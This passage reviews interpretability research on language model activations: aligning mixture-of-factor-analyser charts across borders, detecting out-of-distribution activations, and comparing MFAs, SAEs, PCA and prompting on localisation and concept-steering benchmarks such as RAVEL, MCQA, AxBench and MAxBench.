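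Teh and Roweis's algorithm depends less on points shared between charts, because nearest neighbours on opposite sides of a border can link two charts even if neither point's assignment is uncertain. But in a language model, an activation's nearest neighbours may be similar to it in context and not in the feature of interest. The algorithm would then align the charts by context instead of by the feature.

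### Closed loops and Möbius strips

No choice of maps gives a circle a single continuous coordinate. With an offset of 0.77 at each of the eight borders, the global coordinate grows by 6.12 in one trip around the circle. Chart 8 and chart 1 then disagree by 6.12 at their shared border, although they describe the same point. A different choice of maps can move this disagreement or spread it over several borders, but can't remove it.

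Using more global coordinates than the feature's intrinsic dimension solves this problem. Teh and Roweis fitted 30 one-axis charts to a trefoil knot, a closed curve in three dimensions, and aligned them in two dimensions, where they formed a ring. Brand obtained a similar ring from 900 noisy points, and could use a single coordinate only after removing some points to cut the knot. For a circular feature such as the time of day, the two coordinates cos θ and sin θ would be enough.

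On a Möbius strip, a band whose ends are joined after a half twist, the axes of neighboring charts cannot all be made to match. Suppose eight charts cover the strip, each with one axis along the band and one across it. If the axes along the band all point the same way, and each chart's axis across the band matches the previous chart's, then the last chart's axis across the band points the opposite way from the first chart's where the two meet.

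Reversing the axes of individual charts can make all neighboring charts agree on an ordinary band, but not on a Möbius strip. Each border has the sign +1 if the two charts' axes across the band point the same way there, and −1 if they point opposite ways. Reversing one chart's axis changes the signs at both of its borders, so the product of all eight signs stays the same. That product is +1 on an ordinary band and −1 on a Möbius strip, so at least one border on the Möbius strip always has a reversal. "Left" and "right" across the strip therefore have a consistent meaning only within part of it.

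### Converting coordinates at each border

Another approach keeps the local coordinates and learns how to convert between them, as an atlas requires. A trained MFA already stores enough to do this approximately, since one can reconstruct a point from its coordinate on chart 1 and then compute the coordinate of that reconstruction on chart 2. With axes a₁ and a₂ of length 1, the conversion is

z₂ = a₂ᵀ(μ₁ + z₁a₁ − μ₂).

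At the border of the first two charts, this conversion turns +0.38 into −0.42, close to the correct −0.38. Converting back gives +0.39. The same round trip from the centre of chart 1 turns a coordinate of 0 into 0.20, an error of about 46 minutes. The conversion is therefore reliable only near the border, and the round-trip error shows where it becomes unreliable.

Coomans, Nimier-David and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Atlas Autoencoders and Self-Supervised Chart Selection*, built this idea into a model of images. Each chart has its own neural networks to encode and decode images, so a chart can be curved. Assigning every image to a single chart produces a partition and, as they note, "a partition has no overlaps", so they look for a region near each border, called a portal, where two charts are equally probable and a round trip between them leaves the distribution of coordinates almost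 unchanged. They generate the points in a portal by decoding, so they don't need training images at the border.

They also recorded how often an image generated by one chart was assigned to another, and used the results to link charts. On handwritten digits, this linked charts for 4 and 9 strongly and charts for 2 and 0 hardly at all. A path from one image to another then follows the most probable chain of charts through their portals. Images along these paths stayed realistic, while a straight path through the coordinates of an ordinary autoencoder produced nonsensical ones. Because each pair of charts had only one portal, some chains were longer than necessary.

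Using curved charts also reduces the mismatch at borders. *Atlas-based Manifold Representations for Interpretable Riemannian Machine Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that fits a plane by local PCA and adds a quadratic correction. On the eight-arc circle, a parabola that touches the middle of an arc is 0.003 from the circle at the border, compared with 0.051 for the line.

### Chart alignment on network activations

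No published work seems to join the charts of a language model into one coordinate system for a known curved feature, such as the weekdays or the character count. The closest is *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026), which measures how well coordinates carry over from one chart to the next on general text and code.

Javidnia took about 200,000 activations from layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B, divided them into 128 clusters and ran PCA with 32 axes on each cluster. Javidnia treated an activation as shared by two charts if its two nearest centroids belonged to them, which avoids the problem of sharp responsibilities. A regression on these shared points gave a matrix that converts coordinates from one chart to the other. Javidnia kept only the matrix's rotation (and possibly reflection) and compared it with a second estimate, calculated from the directions of the axes alone.

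If the two estimates differed by the same angle along every axis, the average scores would correspond to about 23 degrees in Llama, 27 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 19 in Gemma 2 2B. So two reasonable ways to align neighbouring charts give noticeably different results, even before errors accumulate over several borders.

Javidnia then multiplied these differences around closed loops of charts. A result other than the identity means no choice of axes can remove all the differences in the loop. The average departure from the identity was 0.55 in Llama and Gemma and 0.69 in Qwen, on a scale where 0 means no net rotation and a random rotation gives about 1. Removing unreliable links in Llama lowered the average to 0.46, but left only 17 of the original 84 loops.

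Javidnia warns that this does not prove that the underlying shape is twisted. The product around a loop can also depend on arbitrary choices of axes, because each matrix in it describes a difference in the coordinates of a different chart. For example, a rotation by 20 degrees on one chart cancels a rotation by −20 degrees on the next. If one axis of the second chart is reversed, its −20 becomes +20 and the product becomes a rotation by 40 degrees, although the activations have not changed. Comparisons at single borders do not have this problem and are better evidence.

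Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy*, follow a loop of inputs instead of a loop of charts. They find the rotation that best aligns the network's features at each input with those at the next, and multiply the rotations together. If the features are flat along the loop, the product is the identity. Their method excludes reflections, so it couldn't detect the reversal on a Möbius strip.

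### Activations outside the training data

Borders also extend into regions with no training data, so an MFA assigns even an unusual activation to some component. Shafran and colleagues note that using more components improves coverage of the training distribution but doesn't guarantee low error in those regions.

The chosen component can be centred far from the activation. One example on the eight-arc circle with noise of 0.05 is an activation at 10 degrees (0:40) but three times as far from the centre as usual. Its scaled squared distance is 1,303 from chart 1, which covers 0:40, and 235 from the chart centred at 6:00, so the 6:00 chart receives more than 99.9% of the responsibility. The line of the 6:00 chart passes close to the point, while the line of chart 1 runs almost perpendicular to the direction in which the point has moved. Steering can produce such activations when it multiplies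 a feature's contribution by a large factor.

The responsibilities don't reveal the problem here, but the squared distance does, since it averages about 2 for ordinary points on this circle. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance under a correct Gaussian model would average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. Real activations are unlikely to match the model that well, so it is safer to compare the distance with those of held-out activations from the same component. Reconstruction error is also useful, although a point far along a chart's axis can have a low error and still be unlike anything in the training data.

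### Checks for a fitted model

The entropy of the responsibilities,

H = −Σ rₖ ln rₖ,

shows whether an activation is on a border. Its exponential, e^H, is the effective number of components. It equals 1 when one component has all the responsibility, 1.25 for a split of 94% to 6%, and 2 for an even split between two. A high value is a reason not to interpret a single component's coordinates. A low value is less informative, because with sharp responsibilities an activation can be very close to a border and still have an entropy near zero. Dividing the log-odds by a constant before computing the entropy makes nearby borders visible. With a constant of 10, log-odds of 20.5 become 2.05, which corresponds to a split of 89% to 11%.

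Comparing models trained from different starting points shows which borders are stable. The numbering of components is arbitrary, so the comparison has to use pairs of activations. It measures what fraction of the pairs that share a component in the first model also share one in the second. If both models divide an evenly filled circle into eight equal arcs, but the borders are shifted by half an arc, only 50% of such pairs stay together. For seven well-separated clusters with one component each, the figure would be 100%. An average over the whole model could hide differences in how the two models divide one concept, so the measurement should use only activations in which that concept varies.

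The same comparison works between models with different numbers of components. Shafran and colleagues released their 12 trained MFAs, so anyone can check whether a border at K = 1,000 is still there at 8,000 and 32,000. Pairs that shared a component will often separate as components become smaller, so pairs that were on opposite sides of the border are more informative. If any of those pairs share a component in a larger model, the border was probably a product of the smaller one.

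The most direct check follows the coordinates along a path with known values, such as character counts from 1 to 150 or temperatures in one-degree steps:

1. Average the activations for each value, and move from one average to the next in small steps.
2. At each step, record the leading component, its local coordinates, the squared distance and the reconstruction.
3. Wherever the leading component changes, convert the old coordinates to the new chart and compare them with the coordinates that the new chart gives.
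4. Reverse or rotate the new chart's axes to match the old ones, and continue.

If the reconstruction and the converted coordinates change smoothly while the raw coordinates jump, the jump comes from the choice of charts. If the reconstruction also jumps, the path may have crossed a gap between clusters, or the new component may describe a different context instead of the next part of the curve. A large squared distance between two averages suggests that the path has left the region where activations occur. For a closed loop such as the months, the path should also return to its starting chart. If any axes are still reversed there, no choice of signs can remove the reversal.

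## Do charts help to locate and steer concepts?

A chart can describe activations accurately but be unrelated to how the model computes its output. Two kinds of experiment test whether a chart is related to that computation. In localisation, researchers look for the part of an activation that carries one variable in the computation, such as the continent a city is in. In steering, they push an activation towards a concept and check whether the model then writes about it. MFAs often do better than SAEs at both, but a single chart fitted to the right data often does as well as an MFA.

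### Localisation by swapping

A localisation test runs the model on two prompts and moves part of the second prompt's activation into the first. If x is the first activation, s is the second and P projects onto the chosen directions, the changed activation is

x′ = x + P(s − x).

If P covers the whole space, x′ equals s and every variable changes. The aim is to find a P that changes only one variable.

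Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods. RAVEL tests facts about entities, with continent, language and country as its variables. Swapping the continent of Paris for that of Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. MCQA uses multiple-choice questions, and its variable is a pointer to the position of the correct answer. Replacing the pointer with one from a question whose second answer is correct should make the model choose the second answer to the current question.

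PCA, SAEs and MFAs supply candidate units, and desiderata-based masking (DBM) learns from labelled examples which of them to swap. For an MFA, the units are the identity of the most probable component and the local coordinates within it. Applying DBM directly to the entries of the activation vector gives a supervised baseline. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the strongest supervised method, learns its own subspace from the examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

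| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | MCQA pointer | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
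| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| | MCQA pointer | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beats the SAE on all eight rows, by 4 to 15 points, and beats DBM on five. It scores slightly higher than DAS on continents but more than 10 points lower on MCQA. On MCQA with Llama, it also scores lower than PCA, which has no regions.

Whether the MFA beats PCA on MCQA depends heavily on the layer. On Gemma, the MFA scores higher at the best layer but at only 8 of the 26 layers overall. On Llama, it scores lower at the best layer but higher at 24 of the 32. A score from one layer is therefore weak evidence of which method finds the pointer more reliably.

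The team also trained these MFAs on each benchmark's own training prompts, instead of using the large ones it had trained on general text. Each layer had its own small MFA, with 25 or 50 components for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and the team reported the best combination of settings. The SAEs were trained on general text and had to represent everything in it, so part of the MFA's lead over them may come from its training data instead of its geometry.

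### Do these tasks need local charts?

Shafran and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove part of a method to see what it contributes. The first replaced the mixture with a single factor analyser, which has one centre and as many axes as one component of the mixture. The single analyser matched the MFA on RAVEL but reached only 35.0% on MCQA for Gemma and 34.8% for Llama. The second, run only on Gemma, let DBM choose among the centroids but not the loadings. RAVEL accuracy hardly changed (86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country), while MCQA fell from 80% to 39%.

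On RAVEL, then, knowing the region is enough, but so is knowing the position in one flat subspace. This makes sense for a variable with few values. The average activations for six continents span at most five dimensions, so they fit easily in a single subspace with 10 or 20 axes. The RAVEL results are not evidence that a model needs many local charts.

The MCQA results are harder to interpret. A score in the mid-30s is close to complete failure, since the full MFA scores 36% on Gemma and 34% on Llama at layer 16, just before its accuracy jumps. The centroids fail, which shows that the pointer varies within regions, so the axes are essential. The single factor analyser also fails, and Shafran and colleagues take this as support for locality too.

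But the mixture differs from the single factor analyser in its number of axes as well as in using local components. The single analyser had 25 or 50 axes in total, while the mixture had that many in each of at least 100 components. PCA, which also uses one set of axes for all activations, reaches 77.9% and 74.3%. One global set of axes can therefore represent the pointer, and the factor analyser may have failed because it had too few. Training a single analyser with many more axes would show whether it failed for that reason or because it lacked local components.

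### Steering towards a centroid

An MFA offers two ways to steer. The first moves an activation x part of the way towards a centroid μ:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ,

where α is a strength between 0 and 1. The second adds a combination of a component's loadings,

x′ = x + Wv,

where v holds the chosen local coordinates. The formulas differ because a centroid is a position in activation space, while loadings describe differences between activations in the same region.

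In a Llama component about superheroes, moving to the centroid promotes names from across the genre, such as Superman, Batman and Deadpool. One loading then promotes words related to Superman, and another film words such as "Warner" and "Nolan". A narrow Gemma component for the word "developing" has separate loadings for symptoms, countries and drugs. Shafran and colleagues offer these examples as qualitative evidence, partly because the individual loadings are determined only up to a rotation.

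The team's steering benchmark scored only the centroids. K-means also produces centroids, but the team did not steer with those, so the scores below provide little evidence about whether a chart's axes help.

The scoring follows *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared steering methods on Gemma-2-2B and 9B and found that prompting worked best, followed by finetuning. Shafran and colleagues steered the model as it continued the words "I think that". They tried 15 strengths for each of 250 randomly chosen centroids or SAE latents per layer and generated eight continuations at each strength. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best strength.

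The median score for MFA centroids was roughly twice that of the SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at layer 8. The centroids also beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation of neutral texts from that of texts about the concept. They scored higher than the SAEs because they expressed the concept better, since their fluency was slightly lower. At Gemma's layer 18, for example, average fluency was 0.85 to 0.90 for the MFAs and 1.00 for the SAE.

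Labels may explain some of this gap, because the SAE descriptions again came from Neuronpedia, while the team generated new ones for the centroids. A latent with a poor description gets a low concept score even if it consistently steers the model towards something else.

Increasing the number of components from 1,000 to 32,000 did not consistently improve results. The team suggests that the extra components mostly split broad concepts into narrower ones, which are just as easy to describe and steer towards. This fits the finding that larger MFAs contain more narrow components. It also means that a good steering score doesn't show that a component represents a whole concept.

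Prompting and ReFT-r1 beat every unsupervised method. ReFT-r1 uses labelled examples to train a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. For someone who already knows which concept they want, a prompt is simpler and works better than an MFA, but an MFA can suggest concepts that nobody has labelled.

### Adding a direction and moving to a position

The comparison with SAEs also used a different intervention for each method. The team interpolated towards MFA centroids but added SAE directions to the activation, because each method had worked better that way in a preliminary test on 100 centroids and 100 latents at Gemma's layer 18. The table gives the mean final scores from that test, out of 2.

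| Unit | Interpolated | Added |
|---|---|---|
| MFA centroid (32,000 components) | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| SAE direction | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The MFA scores higher than the SAE when both methods interpolate, but lower when both add. With each method's better intervention, the scores are 0.24 and 0.195. That gap could be due to chance in a sample of 100, because scores varied widely between units (with a standard deviation of about 0.2). The larger experiment is better evidence that centroids steer well, but it supports only interpolating toward them, not adding them as directions.

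A likely reason is the large average m that activations at one layer share. Write an activation as x = m + f, where f is what distinguishes it, and the centroid as μ = m + c. Interpolation gives

(1 − α)x + αμ = m + (1 − α)f + αc,

which keeps the shared part at its normal size and replaces some of f with c. Addition gives

x + αμ = (1 + α)m + f + αc.

With α = 0.5, the shared part m becomes 1.5 times its normal size, which may disrupt the model regardless of the concept being steered. An SAE can store m in its offset, so its directions can be added without this side effect. Adding α(μ − m) would avoid the problem for centroids too, but the team did not report testing it.

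### Steering across all values of a concept

A centroid can score well by making the model repeat one thing. MAxBench, the benchmark by Appapogu and colleagues, instead tests whether a method has found a whole concept with many values. It compares ten methods on six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, weekdays and years) in four models.

Each method proposes a shape for the concept, such as a line, a flat subspace or a curve. The benchmark draws 30 random points from this shape for each of five test prompts. It steers the model towards each point s with the same formula for every method,

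x′ = (1 − α)x + αs,

which removes the difference between adding and interpolating. A language model rates each output from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for fluency and for following the original instruction.

A fourth score, diversity, measures how evenly the outputs cover the concept. For weekdays it is

2H / ln 7, with H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of mentions that go to day i. If every output names Tuesday, the score is 0. An even split between two days gives 0.71, and an even split among all seven gives 2. For concepts such as animals, half of the score measures diversity of categories (mammals, birds and so on) and half measures diversity of individual animals.

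The overall score is the harmonic mean of all four, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. These are the averages over the six concepts, with the best number of axes for each method:

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA (best single component) | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| SAE (best latents) | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| One factor analyser | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
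| Random directions around the concept's centre | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |

The MFA beats the SAE on two models and loses on the other two. Its results vary greatly between concepts, with a standard deviation of 0.64 on Gemma-3-27B. Prompting is the best method on every model except the smallest, which follows the prompts poorly.

The factor analyser is a single chart, so its scores are the most relevant to whether charts help. It does better than the MFA on three of the four models. PCA and other methods that combine the concept's average activation with a few axes do about as well. The MAxBench results therefore support using charts to represent concepts, but a chart fitted directly to examples of the concept usually does better than one picked from a mixture.

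The scores warrant some caution. Appapogu and colleagues ran the benchmark on a list of unrelated nouns, which should have been hard to represent with a few axes, but on Gemma-3-27B some real concepts scored lower than this list. They also tested only one layer of each model.

### Why the centre matters so much

Appapogu and colleagues compared each flat subspace centred on the concept's average activation with the same subspace centred on the origin. Centring on the average worked better on all four models. On Gemma-3-1B, random directions around the average scored 1.39, almost the same as the MFA's 1.40, although they contain no information about how the concept's values differ. Random directions did badly on the other three models, so the choice of axes also matters there.

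The steering formula explains much of the effect. Suppose again that x = m + f and that the concept's average activation is m + c. A point sampled around this average is s = m + c + Lq, where the columns of L are the axes and q is random. Steering towards it gives

m + (1 − α)f + α(c + Lq).

A point sampled around the origin is only Lq, and steering towards it gives

(1 − α)m + (1 − α)f + αLq.

This second result is missing part of the shared average m and all of c, the part that the concept's values have in common. For animals, c might represent "some animal is about to be named", while Lq determines whether it is a lion or a parrot. Without c, the model is much less likely to name an animal at all.

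Sampling around the origin especially disadvantages methods that use one direction, such as difference-in-means, ReFT-r1, and an SAE latent used alone. The random coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so about half of the points lie on the side facing away from the concept. These methods' low scores are partly a result of how MAxBench samples, and adding the direction with the correct sign might steer better. Appapogu and colleagues tried addition, but the outputs often collapsed to a few values of the concept.

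The MFA has an advantage over the SAE here because each of its components has a centroid. K-means would have the same advantage, since its clusters also have centroids.

### Why one general component is at a disadvantage

The other chart-like methods in MAxBench learn from activations recorded on sentences about the concept. The MFA learns from every token of the Pile, using 9,000 components. The benchmark then selects the component with the highest value of

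(average responsibility on concept activations) − (average responsibility on other activations),

and discards the rest. If a concept extends over several components, as Shafran and colleagues often found, this leaves most of it out. A perfect component for Tuesday would have zero diversity and therefore an overall score of 0, even if six equally good components covered the other days. The test shows whether a single component is enough, but not whether the mixture as a whole represents the concept.

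The benchmark may also put the MFA at a disadvantage by recording activations just before the concept word, in sentences such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is". Many of these sentences end in "is" or "a", and a mixture trained on all tokens may group the activations by that last word. In that case, no component would match the concept that comes next.

Sampling may add to the difficulty. MAxBench sets the spread of the sampled points itself, and the smallest spread it tries equals the smallest norm of a real activation. A component describes only a small region, so many of the points sampled from it probably lie outside that region. A subspace fitted to the whole concept has a wider region to sample from.

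Training on general text can also help. Appapogu and colleagues counted how often the steered outputs named something not in the concept data. For countries on Gemma-3-1B, the MFA produced 65 such mentions and the factor analyser 26. For animals on Llama, the counts were 64 and 25. The results were uneven, with only four new mentions of countries on Llama. Still, some components evidently cover more of a concept than the examples used to select them.

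A fairer test of the mixture would sample from several components, in proportion to their responsibility for the concept's activations. Separately, fitting a small MFA to the same concept data as the other methods would show how much the general training reduces the mixture's performance.

### Weekdays and splines

Weekdays are the concept in MAxBench for which the geometry is best known. The scores for this concept alone are:

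| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA (best single component) | 1.34 | 1.55 | 0.32 | 1.51 |
| SAE (best latents) | 0.61 | 0.54 | 1.40 | 1.31 |
| One factor analyser | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| Prompting | 0.86 | 1.80 | 1.86 | 1.87 |

The MFA beats the SAE on every model except Llama. Its scores on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen are also too high for the chosen component to have produced just one day. Even if the other three scores were perfect, an overall score above 1.5 would require more diversity than an even split between two days. This is some evidence that one component can hold several weekdays, although widely spread samples may have reached days outside its region.

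The score of 0.32 on Llama is far below the 1.38 that a component would get if it produced only two days but did everything else perfectly. Even if the other three scores were perfect, the fourth would have to be about 0.09 to give 0.32. The outputs probably seldom mentioned any day, or almost always mentioned the same one. Llama's components tend to be broad, which suggested that all seven days might share one, but this result is evidence against that. It doesn't show whether the days were split among several components or absorbed into one about something else.

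For weekdays, MAxBench also tested a spline, a smooth curve through the days' average activations in calendar order. Sampling from the curve scored 1.93 on Gemma-3-27B, 1.71 on Llama and 1.73 on Qwen. Fitting the curve without some of the days lowered the scores to 1.84, 1.69 and 1.64.

The spline clearly beats the factor analyser on Gemma-3-27B, roughly ties with it on Qwen and loses on Llama. Following the curve therefore brings little benefit in this test. This may be partly because the test requires only a variety of days. A random point in the plane of the ring usually lies closer to one day than to the others, so it can produce a day without lying on the curve. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the model names the day the point was aimed at, or goes through the days in order.

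Wurgaft and colleagues found that a straight line between distant days cuts through the middle of the ring, so order matters when steering has to move gradually from one value to another. Interpolating towards a distant centroid follows the same kind of line. Shafran and colleagues used strengths of at most 0.8, so their interpolation stops before the centroid.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem for another kind of curve. The team studied how a language model represents the parameters of a probability distribution, given samples from it in the prompt. Steering in a straight line often left the manifold and changed more than the intended parameter, while steering along the manifold's curve stayed closer to the intended change. Their method covers the manifold with linear probes, so local linear pieces can guide steering along a curve.

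An MFA could do something similar by moving through a chain of neighbouring centroids, using each component's axes for the steps between them and converting the coordinates when it crosses from one component to the next. Neither Shafran and colleagues nor MAxBench tested such a path.
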